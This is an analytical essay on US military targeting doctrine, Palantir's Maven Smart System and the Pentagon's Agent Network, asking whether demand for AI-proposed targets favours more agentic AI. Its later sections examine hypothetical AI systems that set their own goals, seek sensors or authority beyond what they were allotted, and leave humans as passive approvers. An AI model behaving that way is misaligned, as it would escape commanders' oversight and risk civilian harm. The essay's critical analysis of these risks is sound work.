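# Military demand for AI that proposes targets, and whether it favours more agentic AI

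## How targets are chosen, and what it means for software to propose one

Military targeting is the work of deciding what to attack, in what order and by what means. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (2026), from the British defence institute RUSI, applies the term to a process that begins well before anyone uses force and lasts much longer than the strike itself, which is what the press usually means by the word. Much of this process is desk work.

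Armed forces now use software for some of the desk work of choosing targets, including the initial proposal of a target. The best-known American case is the Pentagon's Maven Smart System, which presents staff officers with lists of proposed targets. One worry is that military demand for proposed targets will push AI towards systems that set their own goals and gather resources for themselves. Judging that worry requires knowing what a proposed target is and how much normally happens between the proposal and the attack.

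### The targeting cycle

*Joint Publication 3-60* (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2018) defines a target as an entity or object that performs a function for the adversary and that the force is considering for action. It may be a facility, a person, a piece of equipment, an organisation or something virtual, such as a website. *Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) quotes an example from a companion manual, in which a front company that ships lethal aid to a terrorist network is a target, but the network itself is the adversary and so is not. In American usage, then, calling something a target means that the force is considering action against it, which does not in itself permit an attack.

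The US procedure has six phases. In the first, a joint force commander, the officer in charge of forces from several services, sets objectives and issues guidance on priorities, the criteria for identifying targets and what the force may do to them. In the second, the staff identifies targets that would serve those objectives if struck, then lists and ranks them. In the third, specialists match weapons or other means to each target and estimate the effects, including harm to civilians. In the fourth, the commander approves, amends or rejects the ranked list, and the force's air, land and maritime components issue orders. In the fifth, units plan the attack in detail and carry it out. In the sixth, analysts assess what the attack did and whether to repeat it. The phases overlap and loop back to earlier ones, and new guidance from the commander can reopen any of them.

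The Joint Chiefs have revised the publication since 2018, but its basic structure has lasted. The U.S. Marine Corps keeps the same six phases in *Marine Air-Ground Task Force Targeting* (2025). The U.S. Air Force announced in its *Doctrine Quarterly* (2026) that it had reissued its own targeting doctrine on 1 May 2026 to follow the joint revision, changing 50 definitions and adding requirements on civilian harm.

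The targeting cycle runs at two speeds. Deliberate targeting covers known targets, with strikes planned days or weeks in advance, according to the Marine Corps. Dynamic targeting covers targets found too late for that process, with a planning horizon of hours.

### One launcher, from detection to attack

To illustrate who does what, suppose a joint force is fighting a state that has road-mobile ballistic missiles, and the commander's guidance lists them among the top priorities. A satellite image shows a long vehicle half under the roof of a depot outside a town. An imagery analyst thinks it is a launcher, the truck that carries a missile and raises it to fire.

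The analyst's section proposes the site and opens an electronic target folder, which will hold the intelligence, planning and legal material on it. The Joint Chiefs call this a target development nomination. Once a target has passed its checks, a component nominates it again, this time for attack within a set period. Both steps are target nomination in the plain sense, since someone puts forward a specific person, object or place as a candidate for attack before anyone has approved it. Software that fills the first list of nominations passes its output to people who still have nearly all the checking to do, while software that fills the second picks among entries that other people have already checked.

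Target developers then ask what the launcher does for the missile force. That force also depends on resupply vehicles, fuel stores, command links and weather radars, and a fuel store may matter more than the launcher. According to the Joint Chiefs, a target's real importance lies in its relationship to the other targets in its system, so nominating targets well involves more than recognising objects in images.

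When the folder meets a set standard, the site goes on a list of candidates. If the commander sees a high risk that analysts have misread the site, or that it also has a civilian use, the intelligence agencies vet it. Vetting is optional, and the Joint Chiefs advise against requiring it for every target because that would strain the agencies and leave too little attention for the risky cases. Validation is always required. A validation board or similar body checks that the candidate serves the commander's objectives and complies with the law of war and the rules of engagement. The commander's legal adviser, the staff judge advocate, advises on such decisions. The depot passes and joins the joint target list. If the board had attached conditions, such as a ban on certain munitions, the depot would have gone on a restricted list instead. Hospitals and schools belong on a separate no-strike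 list.

The air component then nominates the depot for the coming period. Staff officers, normally also in the air component, merge the nominations from all components into one draft in priority order. If the draft holds more targets than the force can attack, they draw a "cut line" where they expect resources to run out. This matters for any claim about demand, because a force that already has more valid targets than its aircraft can attack gains little from a longer list unless the new entries are better than the old ones.

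Weapon pairing, or "weaponeering", comes next. Specialists calculate what type of munition would have the desired effect on the depot, and how many the force would need. Trained and certified staff estimate the collateral damage. Where civilians may die, the Joint Chiefs do not allow the decision to rest solely on "a mechanistic or numeric process". If the expected harm exceeds a set threshold, the case goes to the Secretary of Defense or the president. Otherwise the joint force commander hears a briefing on the plan and approves the list. The air component sends out tasking orders, a squadron plans the mission, and an aircrew flies it.

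Suppose instead that the truck drives off at dusk, before the mission. The force knows that the launcher exists but no longer knows where it is, which is the usual problem with mobile missiles, so the staff turns to a faster sequence: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess.

| Step | What happens to the launcher | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| Find | A drone's sensor picks up a large vehicle on a forest road, and it looks worth evaluating | Sensor crews and intelligence analysts |
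| Fix | More sensors turn to it, confirm what it is, pin down its position and help estimate how long it will stay exposed | Analysts and the staff who assign sensors |
| Track | Sensors hold it in view; if they lose it, the staff goes back a step | Sensor crews |
| Target | The staff validates it, estimates collateral damage, picks a weapon and obtains a decision to attack | Operations staff, with legal advice, and a commander with authority to approve |
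| Engage | An aircraft receives the order and attacks, while checks on the vehicle's identity continue | The component in charge of the attack and its crew |
| Assess | Analysts make a first estimate of the damage and may recommend another strike | Analysts and operations staff |

These steps can run in parallel. An aircraft that carries both sensors and weapons may complete nearly all of them alone, with a much shorter approval process. The Joint Chiefs insist that the general standards of diligence stay the same, though the staff may know less about a fleeting target than about a planned one.

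Speed comes largely from deciding things beforehand. Only the joint force commander can declare a target or set of targets "time-sensitive", and in doing so accepts the higher risk of attacking in a hurry. By the time the truck appears on the forest road, the commander has already judged that launchers are worth that risk. The staff that night only have to decide whether this vehicle is a launcher and whether they can lawfully strike it here and now.

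### What makes an object a lawful target

For objects, the core legal test comes from Article 52 of Additional Protocol I (1977) to the Geneva Conventions. Attackers may strike only military objectives, which must meet two conditions. The object must make an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying, capturing or neutralising it, in whole or in part, must offer a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A missile launcher meets the first condition by its nature. The depot is ordinary civilian property that meets it, if at all, through use, and may stop doing so when the truck leaves, so a correct assessment can go out of date overnight. If there is doubt about whether a place normally devoted to civilian purposes, such as a house or a school, is contributing to military action, attackers must presume that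 it is not. Under the rules as set out by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the only people attackers may directly target are combatants, fighters and civilians taking a direct part in hostilities. An attack on a lawful target can still be unlawful. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify what they are striking, and must hold back if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.

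The United States signed the Protocol in 1977 but never ratified it, according to the reference entry *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. That makes little difference for this test. *Definition of military objectives*, in the Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law, treats the definition as customary law that binds every state. *Military objectives*, from NATO's cyber defence centre (CCDCOE), quotes Brian Egan, a State Department legal adviser, who in 2016 listed the same wording among the rules that the United States regards as customary in conflicts with non-state groups.

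### Software that proposes and weapons that fire

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), written for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, compares the two kinds of system in its title by their place in the targeting cycle. It condenses the cycle to four phases: setting goals, identifying targets, executing the mission and assessing the result.

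An autonomous weapon system, once someone has activated it, can identify, select and attack targets without further human intervention. US policy, in Directive 3000.09, uses a similar definition. Such systems operate only in the mission execution stage of the targeting cycle. They need not contain AI, and some people count landmines among them. A decision-support system informs or recommends but does not itself carry out an attack, and it can appear anywhere in the cycle. It may describe a situation, forecast what the enemy will do or recommend an action, which includes nominating a target.

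The reported uses are uneven across the phases. In target identification, Blanchard and Bruun describe software that marks a person as a potential target because data on their daily movements and habits correlate with data on people already under suspicion. In mission execution, they cite Israel's "Where's Daddy?", which reportedly uses mobile phone locations to alert operators when a person they have already selected arrives at a given place. They judge meaningful AI support for setting overall goals to be "more of an aspiration than an actuality", though they allow that wargaming software may shape goals indirectly.

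In the launcher case, a decision-support system might flag the vehicle in the satellite image, draft the folder, suggest a rank and propose a munition. A person would then decide whether to strike that vehicle, relying on what the software had shown. An autonomous weapon might instead circle over the forest with a stored profile of launchers and strike whatever matched. Humans would still make a decision, but in general terms and in advance, and the machine would apply it to a particular truck. If the weapon mistook a timber lorry for a launcher, it would hit the lorry unless something intervened. The same mistake in a decision-support system would do harm only if somebody believed it and acted on it.

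The phrase "decision support" is reassuring mostly because of that extra human step, but the line between supporting a decision and making it is less firm than the definitions suggest. Blanchard and Bruun point to the American Patriot air defence system, which has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to engage, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages by itself. They conclude that how a system is classified can depend on its configuration, the rules of engagement and the command arrangements around it. They also note that software which ranks targets influences which ones its user looks at. An operator who can reject bad proposals may still miss a better target that the software didn't show.

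### The claim in four premises

The worry about goals and resources is really a chain of claims:

1. Armed forces reward more nominations and faster ones, by buying, keeping and extending the tools that supply them.
2. That reward favours agentic AI, meaning AI that pursues an objective over many steps, choosing its own intermediate actions and using tools with little prompting.
3. Such systems come to generate goals, in the sense of setting ends or criteria that no person gave them.
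4. They also come to seek resources: sensors, data, computing power, access or authority beyond what anyone allotted them.

The targeting cycle complicates each step of the argument that military demand favours more agentic AI. The cut line limits the value of nominating more targets, but the example of the truck on the forest road shows why a commander would want faster nominations. Even then, a fast image classifier might work as well as an agent, in which case the demand for speed would not favour more agentic AI.

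The commander sets the goals at the start of the targeting procedure. Software that finds a thousand vehicles matching the commander's description of a launcher has set no goal of its own. Software that analyses the missile force and proposes its fuel store as a target instead comes closer to doing so, because nobody had named the fuel store, although the software chose it to serve the commander's objective.

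Resources raise a similar difficulty. The Joint Chiefs say demand for intelligence sensors has generally exceeded supply, and any person or system that nominates targets would do the job better with more of them. Requesting another drone through the officer who assigns them is ordinary staff work, but resource seeking becomes worrying when a system tries to get the drone some other way.

Militaries may also start using agents in targeting for reasons unrelated to nominating targets, such as a general fashion for agents. The concerns about goals and resources would still apply, but the demand for targets would not be their cause.

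Whether or not any of the four premises is true, there is a separate question of when human approval stops being a decision. Even a simple ranking program would raise it if the people using the program stopped checking its output. Blanchard and Bruun warn that over-reliance on such systems can turn a person into "a passive approver of system recommendations". This is hard to determine because approval in targeting has always relied on other people's work. A joint force commander signs a list that others have compiled, and may delegate both validation and the approval of the list. A commander who approves two hundred targets without opening any of the folders has not handed anything to a machine, provided that analysts, lawyers and a validation board did open them. The same can't be said if software wrote the folders and each person in the process assumed that someone else had read them.

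## Maven Smart System: from image detection to lists of proposed targets

The Maven Smart System is a good case for judging how much of this work software can take over, because soldiers, officials and its maker have described it publicly in some detail. The name Maven refers both to a set of computer-vision models and to a platform that uses their output. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial imagery for the US government, has run the models, which find objects in pictures. The platform, the Maven Smart System, is map-based software from Palantir that displays those detections beside many other kinds of data and moves a target through the steps up to a strike order. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats the models as one of the platform's many feeds. Published accuracy figures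 are mostly for the models. The speed and staffing figures are for the platform and the people using it, so they don't show whether the detections are correct.

### From a satellite image to a strike order

Before Maven, analysts might have pieced together what they knew about the launcher half under its depot roof from several unconnected systems, sometimes from printouts at different terminals. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said in March 2026 that gathering data had taken 97 per cent of the time and analysing it 3 per cent. The platform puts data feeds on a single map, including drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents. In 2024 Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 feeds, and industry contacts told CSIS that the number has since grown significantly. The army's V Corps also uses social media posts, according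 to *The Brain of the Battlefield* (Blanco, 2026).

Computer vision turns some of this into detections. A model learns from pictures in which people have marked and named the objects. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's 2026 book *Project Maven*, gives 10,000 as the number of labelled images that one algorithm might need. In a new picture, the model marks whatever resembles the objects it has learned and assigns each a class, and the platform shows the result as a yellow box on the user's screen. The box over the depot would show only that the model had classed an object at these coordinates as a "launcher", not whether anyone should attack it.

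Christopher Chabrier-Montijo, a targeting officer at the XVIII Airborne Corps, an army headquarters in North Carolina that deploys at short notice, wrote the fullest first-hand account of what happens next. His mid-2023 Field Artillery Association article, *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment*, describes an NGA tool that searches optical and radar satellite images for launchers, towed guns, radars, ships and other equipment. Once a model has processed an image, its detections appear on the map for the whole staff, so people can see them before anyone has vetted them. Analysts accept or reject the detections, and their decisions help improve the model.

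The staff then vets and validates what is left against three documents the commander has already approved. The high-payoff target list names the kinds of target whose loss would help the commander most. The target selection standards set how recent and precise the information must be, so the staff might accept a launcher that analysts saw ten minutes ago but reject one from yesterday's image. The attack guidance matrix sets how and how soon to attack each kind of target.

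Targets that pass go to the Target Workbench, a board inside the platform where the staff nominates them and puts them in order of priority. The Workbench passes each target to the artillery's fire-control software or publishes it as a track that other forces can read. In an exercise in January 2023, the corps and Central Command detected training equipment at bases in North Carolina and Nevada and nominated targets on the Workbench. An artillery brigade fired live rounds at the Nevada site, and a B-52 bomber dropped live bombs at the North Carolina site. Chabrier-Montijo adds that the staff could complete the separate review for sensitive targets within two hours.

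The platform also helps to match targets with weapons. An algorithm proposes and ranks aircraft, guns or other units that could make the strike, and the user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrated this at a Palantir event in March 2026. According to Business Insider's *Palantir's Project Maven and how the AI tool helps the military* (2026), he narrowed a list of potential targets to one car in a car park, and the software picked a heavy machine gun on an armoured vehicle as the best means of attack. "Left click, right click, left click," he said. The article doesn't mention legal review or an estimate of collateral damage, which are both part of the Joint Chiefs' procedure, so the demonstration shows how the interface works better than it shows how a real strike is approved.

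A person must still give that approval. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), the main outside study of how the corps developed the platform, calls it a decision-support system that moves a strike request up the chain of command. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the 2026 campaign against Iran as head of Central Command, said that month that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when. CSET, the Georgetown University centre that published Probasco's study, quotes him at the start of a later report. These statements describe what the staff does, but they don't establish whether the software would block a target that nobody had validated or only record who approved the strike.

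Since Palantir added a language model in late 2024, commanders have been able to ask for lists of targets by type, such as radar stations or senior commanders, and have the system rank them by strategic importance. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), it can also read damage reports after a strike and produce new lists within minutes. With this function the software assembles the list, whereas in the corps's 2023 procedure officers moved detections onto the board one by one or in batches.

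### From drone video to a program of record

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in 2017 because its drones recorded more video than analysts could watch. The first version failed. Stanley said at the same Palantir event that the models could identify cars and people well enough, but that the staffs receiving the detections worked with whiteboards, PowerPoint, paper, chat and email, and had no way to absorb them. "The real issue is workflow," he said, as Pirate Wires reports. Google, an early partner, left in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took its place soon afterwards.

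Much of the present platform grew out of Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises in which the XVIII Airborne Corps finds practice targets, works through the approvals and fires at them. Developers released, tested and revised the software in 90-day cycles, with their engineers sitting beside the soldiers. General Michael Kurilla, who backed the work at the corps and later at Central Command, judged the team more by how efficient targeting became than by software milestones, according to Probasco. That is fairly direct evidence for the first premise, that armed forces reward faster nomination. It lends less support to the second, because the gains that Stanley and Probasco describe came largely from putting data, detections and approvals into one system, which doesn't require an agent.

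The Pentagon raised the ceiling of its Maven contract above $1 billion in 2025. In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make the platform a program of record by the end of the fiscal year in September. A program of record is a formally approved acquisition programme with its own place in the budget. NGA's computer-vision programme already had that status, according to Executive Gov's *Vice Adm. Frank Whitworth on NGA Maven, GEOINT AI*. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that Feinberg's memo promised "stable funding" and that all the combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations in a region or field, were already using the platform.

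The number of users has risen steeply. CSIS cites a report of more than 20,000 in May 2025. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, put the figure at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 that September (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026). The Iran war took place between those two dates. Expanded licences took effect on 1 October, and the Marine Corps moved to open more accounts (Vincent, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*, 2026). In late November the Coast Guard included the platform in its modernisation plans (Harper, *Coast Guard's updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System*, 2026).

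These numbers are too high as a measure of demand for targets. In 2024, an admiral at Central Command told a conference that the command had about 13,000 accounts but only about 2,500 regular users (Breaking Defense, 2024). Many newer users may not work on targeting, since the platform now also supports logistics, readiness and budgeting (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*).

### The figures for speed and scale

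In the best-known comparison, Probasco wrote that the corps, using Maven, had shown it could match the performance of the time-critical targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war, which many regard as the most efficient in US military history. The corps's cell had roughly 20 people, she wrote, whereas the older one "benefitted from" more than 2,000 staff.

Her team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024 and watched one exercise. They studied how the military and its contractors built the system and deliberately left out details of its use. The study therefore gives no target counts, times or error rates for either cell, and it is unclear what "performance" means in the comparison. It is also unclear whether all 2,000 people worked in the older cell or some only supported it. The 2003 cell was also choosing real targets in a war, while the corps was practising.

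Later versions of the claim are stronger than the original. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then director of NGA, said in 2025 that the corps could "match and even exceed" the Iraq cell, Breaking Defense reported. CSET's 2026 report says 20 people accomplished what had "required" 2,000, citing Probasco. Joe O'Callaghan, the retired colonel who led the work at the corps, gave a more modest ratio on a podcast, saying that Maven let a staff plan an operation on the scale of the Iraq war with a tenth of the manpower. The Ukrainian outlet Hvylya reported his remark, which it took from *The Economist*. Planning a war and running a targeting cell are different jobs, so both ratios could be right. But the one-to-a-hundred ratio rests on a single passage in a study that measured something else.

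A second figure, a thousand decisions an hour, is an ambition. Probasco reports that army leaders "hope" for units to make that many good decisions, and Whitworth still called it a "vision" in a May 2025 speech (Breaking Defense, 2025). The corps has run exercises under that name, but Chabrier-Montijo explains that they inject thousands of detections into the system to stress the analysts. Dismissing a target also counts as a decision, so a thousand decisions could yield very few nominations. If 20 people shared the work equally, each would have 72 seconds per target. That may be enough to reject a timber lorry in a clear image, but it is very little time to decide whether a depot still has a civilian use.

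Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that the platform could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 afterwards. In her book, an unnamed NGA official similarly claims a fivefold gain in speed. Neither account defines a processed target, which might be a detection that someone looked at or a complete folder ready for approval.

On 2 March 2026, General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, announced that US forces had struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran (Operation Epic Fury). CSIS says that Maven helped and that the total was ten times what was possible before the platform existed, but does not explain how it calculated the earlier capacity.

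In Iran Watch's transcript, *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs* (2026), Caine describes the opening strikes as the result of months and in some cases years of planning "against this particular target set". His prepared remarks do not mention Maven. The first targets included headquarters, missile sites, air defences and ships, according to a Central Command list in Defense One (2026). Planners can find and study many such targets long before a war. Central Command counted more than 1,250 targets struck in the first 48 hours, according to WDEF's *U.S. struck more than 1,250 targets in first 48 hours*, which suggests that the second day added only a few hundred. That drop fits Caine's explanation, because there would be no obvious reason for a system finding most of its targets afresh to slow down so sharply. The supply of aircraft and missiles could also explain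 it.

By 6 April the total had passed 13,000, according to CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026). That is about 340 a day over 38 days, or roughly 7 per cent of the 5,000 a day that Manson says the platform could process. If her figure refers to something close to finished nominations, the force had far more nominated targets than it could strike, and most would have fallen below the cut line.

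### How often the software is wrong

The public accuracy results are old and cover only the detection models. According to press accounts, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time in earlier tests, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts working with the corps. The review of Manson's book reports that models with a 70 per cent success rate in Afghanistan fell to 30 per cent in the Philippines, where people stood out less against green jungle than they had against dusty ground. The models also performed poorly in Ukrainian snow and on Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. Soldiers in Probasco's study noticed accuracy drop when the weather changed and asked the developers for improvements. In some cases, operators switched off the less accurate algorithms.

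CSIS reports that the platform has improved dramatically since Probasco's assessment, so these percentages are out of date and are weak evidence of its accuracy in 2026. Even current figures would be hard to interpret, because "success rate" can mean several things. Suppose an image shows 10,000 vehicles, 20 of them launchers. A model that finds 90 per cent of the launchers and mistakes 1 per cent of the other vehicles for launchers will mark 18 launchers and about 100 other vehicles. Its makers could truthfully report that it classifies about 99 per cent of vehicles correctly, but only about 15 per cent of the vehicles it marked would be launchers, and an analyst would need to reject the rest.

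For this reason, the number of detections and nominations that analysts reject would be more informative than the number of strikes, but the Pentagon has not published it. A low number could mean that the software is excellent or that analysts have stopped checking its output. Telling which would require a later check of the targets they approved, and no error rate from such a check is public for Maven.

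The Pentagon also hasn't said how many of the struck targets the software proposed first. Stanley said in September 2026 that Maven had helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, but that total doesn't show how many Maven proposed first. When a force runs its targeting through one platform, the total can include a headquarters that an analyst identified years ago as well as new detections. Conversely, some of the first day's "preplanned" targets may have begun as Maven detections in 2024 or 2025.

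The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how Maven had performed in Iran, according to Al-Monitor (2026). Klare calls the role of AI unclear even in the strike on a school in Minab that killed more than 170 people. Jon Bateman, introducing an interview with Manson for the Carnegie Endowment, complained that the government would not tell the public what these systems do or whether they work.

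### Which steps are detection, nomination and human decision

Set against the targeting cycle, the public descriptions of Maven suggest the following division of labour.

| Step | What the software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Setting criteria | Holds the data and instructions that the staff has entered | The commander approves the priorities, standards and attack guidance |
| Detection | Marks objects in imagery and assigns each a class | Analysts accept or reject the result |
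| Nomination | Holds and sorts candidates on the Workbench; newer versions also compile and rank lists on request | Staff officers put candidates forward, or ask for a list and review it |
| Validation | Brings the relevant data onto one screen | The staff checks identity, lawfulness and relevance, with legal advice |
| Weapon pairing | Ranks the units that could strike | A user compares them and picks one |
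| Approval and attack | Carries the request up and the order down | A commander approves, and a crew or battery attacks |

Detection and nomination are less distinct than they appear in the table. The commander had already set the priority of the launcher on the forest road, so its nomination follows nearly automatically once an analyst confirms the yellow box, even though the model has only recognised a shape. Proposing the fuel store instead requires analysing the whole missile force, which was the staff's job in the procedure that Chabrier-Montijo described in 2023.

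When an officer asks the newer software for the most important missile targets and it returns a ranked list, the software is nominating targets in the full sense. The officer names the category, but the software selects which of the many known objects in it to show, using a standard of importance that the officer may not have spelled out.

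## When a targeting tool becomes an agent

When an officer asks Maven for a ranked list of missile targets, a human still starts the search. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, a project in which AI agents continuously search intelligence and operational systems and bring options to commanders. Whether demand for targets favours agentic AI depends partly on how agentic each of these tools is, and suppliers and officials use the word "agent" loosely.

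### Agency as a matter of degree

There is no widely accepted definition of an AI agent, as *The AI Agent Index* (2025) acknowledges in its survey of such systems. It borrows a description from *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023), which treats agency as something a system can have more or less of. Four characteristics raise it, especially in combination:

- **Underspecification:** how far the system can reach a goal without instructions on how to do it.
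- **Directness of impact:** how far its actions affect the world with no person in between.
- **Goal-directedness:** how far it behaves as if built to achieve a particular measurable objective.
- **Long-term planning:** how far it makes decisions that depend on one another over time.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, turn a similar idea into scales from 0 to 5 for autonomy (how much a system does without direction), efficacy (how much it can change, and in what surroundings), goal complexity and generality. A Waymo self-driving car scores 4 for autonomy but 2 for generality, because it can only drive. ChatGPT-3.5 is more general and much less autonomous.

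For targeting software, it helps to divide the subject into five questions:

- How open is the objective? "Mark every launcher" leaves little room for interpretation, while "find what would most hamper the missile force" leaves a great deal.
- How many steps does the system take between prompts?
- Does it start work, or turn to a new subject, on its own initiative?
- Which tools can it use, such as databases, other models or sensors?
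- Does it keep memory and plans from one task to the next?

Initiative is a separate question because an autonomy scale can hide whether a system starts tasks on its own. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, a middling 3 for autonomy, although people start and end every game. The score reflects what the program does once it is running.

None of the five questions is about whether the system can fire a weapon. A landmine has almost no agency even though it kills without anyone's approval, and a system that plans for weeks might only write memos. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat the ability to act directly as part of efficacy. They call an environment "mediated" if the system can affect the physical world only through people, as is the case for any software that nominates targets. Mediation lowers the score less than one might expect, since a system with comprehensive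 influence over a mediated environment still gets 4 out of 5, the same as the Waymo car. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel offer these scores only as rough guides, but the grid reflects the fact that software can shape a decision by controlling what the decision-maker sees. The same software would rate low on directness of impact, the measure in the 2023 paper, however influential it became.

### A classifier and a language model with a list

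The image classifier that draws yellow boxes around launchers scores low on nearly every measure of agency. During training, people fixed the classes of object it can identify. It performs one operation on each image, uses no tools and retains nothing from earlier images.

A language model that ranks targets has a more open-ended task. In March 2026 a defence official said the military might feed a list of possible targets into a generative AI system for classified settings and ask which to strike first, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Pentagon nears use of untested AI in life-and-death war targeting decisions* (2026), which excerpts a report by MIT Technology Review. The official said people would vet the recommendations.

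Suppose the list has forty entries, including the depot with the launcher and the missile force's fuel store. A person chose the entries and decided when to ask, so the model takes no initiative. It may also answer in a single step. But, as with Maven's ranked lists, the officer may not have said whether "first" means the target whose loss would be felt soonest, the one hardest to replace or the one most likely to move. The task therefore leaves a good deal of judgement to a system that is barely an agent.

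Press accounts disagree about whether a language model did something like this in Iran. The Decoder, relaying the Washington Post, reports that Maven, with Anthropic's Claude built in, suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) cites Shashank Joshi of *The Economist*, who says Claude does not directly recommend targets but helps to synchronise Maven's other modules and models. Both could be right if the Post was describing the whole platform and Joshi only the chatbot. The supporting role may even be the more agentic one, because a model that coordinates other modules may have to work out which to call and in what order, while a model that only ranks a list does not.

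### Agent Network and the AI Acceleration Strategy

Agent Network comes from the AI Acceleration Strategy, which Secretary Pete Hegseth issued in a memo on 9 January 2026. In it, the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration has renamed the Department of Defense, orders the armed forces to become "AI-first" and sets up seven "pace-setting projects":

| Area | Project | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
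| Warfighting | Swarm Forge | Find and test new ways of fighting with AI, and against it |
| Warfighting | Agent Network | Develop agents for battle management and decision support |
| Warfighting | Ender's Foundry | Speed up AI-enabled simulation |
| Intelligence | Open Arsenal | Turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years" |
| Intelligence | Project Grant | Make deterrence more dynamic |
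| Enterprise | GenAI.mil | Give all staff access to leading AI models |
| Enterprise | Enterprise Agents | Work out how to build and deploy agents for office work |

Each project has a single leader who must show progress every month, and its users must give a first demonstration within six months. Hegseth ordered officials to measure how fast each project deploys its systems. When they buy models, a main criterion must be whether the supplier can deliver its latest ones within 30 days of public release. Future funding is to depend mainly on how much people use a system and what it does for the mission. The memo treats moving too slowly as a bigger risk than "imperfect alignment". It doesn't define alignment, which in AI research usually means how far a system does what its makers or users intend.

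Some defence analysts want agents for reasons beyond targeting. In *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, Jensen and Strohmeyer argue that the American staff system, which they trace to Napoleon, is too slow for modern war, and that smaller staffs working with AI produce better options sooner. They also want human experts to verify recommendations and take over if networks fail. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, which leads Agent Network, supported their study, and Strohmeyer works for Scale AI.

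The Pentagon announced Agent Network on 25 June, two weeks before the six-month deadline. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, agents "continuously scan defense intelligence and operational systems" and turn what they find into clearly presented options within seconds. The partners are Pacific Command, Southern Command and European Command, but not Central Command, which ran the war with Iran. Perez reports in the trade outlet MeriTalk that the first uses involve military decision-making and "predictive targeting". Officials want units to draw agents from a common network instead of each building its own tools.

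The release names two companies. Palantir supplies the command software that also underlies Maven. Lumbra supplies orchestration software, which divides work among agents and coordinates them. The firm has 17 people, and its chief executive, Aaron Brown, was a CIA operations officer and an Army Ranger, according to the Belfer Center at Harvard.

The Department does not say how many steps the agents take, what they remember or which language models they run on. Lumbra's job advertisement *Applied AI Engineer, Core Platform* describes a product called Nebula, in which several agents can work together, call tools, carry out "complex, multi-step action chains" and keep short-, medium- and long-term memory across projects. The engineer would also have to make the results traceable, with citations that a user can verify. If Agent Network uses most of these features, it is far more agentic than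 a classifier or a ranking prompt. But the advertisement doesn't mention Agent Network, and a supplier may deliver only part of its product for a given contract.

### What the Department denies

The release states that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets". The agents do not launch attacks by themselves, so the denial about striking is fairly clear, but whether they autonomously select targets depends on what "select" covers.

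Suppose the agents go through the night's reports on the missile force, find several hundred sites that fit the commander's guidance and put three on the screen: the depot, the fuel store and a railway bridge. The commander chooses the fuel store. If selecting means deciding what to attack, the commander has selected the target. But the software picked the three options, and the commander may never learn what the other sites were. In its statement, the Department denies that the agents make the final choice, but not that they nominate targets or decide which candidates to leave out. A system that presents targeting options can hardly avoid doing both.

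The word "autonomously" narrows the denial further, because the sentence would still be literally true if the software carried out a strike after a person had approved it. The June release describes no such function, but the January memo described Agent Network's scope as "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it. Either the project had become narrower by June, or the release covers only its first uses.

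In the same sentence, the Department promises that the network "ensures commanders remain in charge of every decision", but it doesn't explain what in the software would ensure this, such as a lock that stops a target from moving to the next step until someone has opened the evidence.

### One approval from sensor to weapon

In *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, Rozouvan reports for the defence publisher Janes on conversations with Palantir representatives in May 2026. They said that parts of the platform behind Maven can be automated to the point where a person approves a target and the system then connects everything from the sensor to the weapon. In trials, a soldier on the ground approved targeting information and passed it on by phone or tablet. Polly Scully, who leads Palantir's UK defence business, said that a human stays in the loop and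 that armed forces can choose how much to automate, within the law.

One of the company's examples has a second human step. The platform sends a message over Link 16, a military data link, straight to an aircraft's fire-control computer, and the pilot confirms the attack by releasing the missile. The pilot could refuse, but would have little information beyond the message. In a chain without a pilot, there might be no human decision after the first approval.

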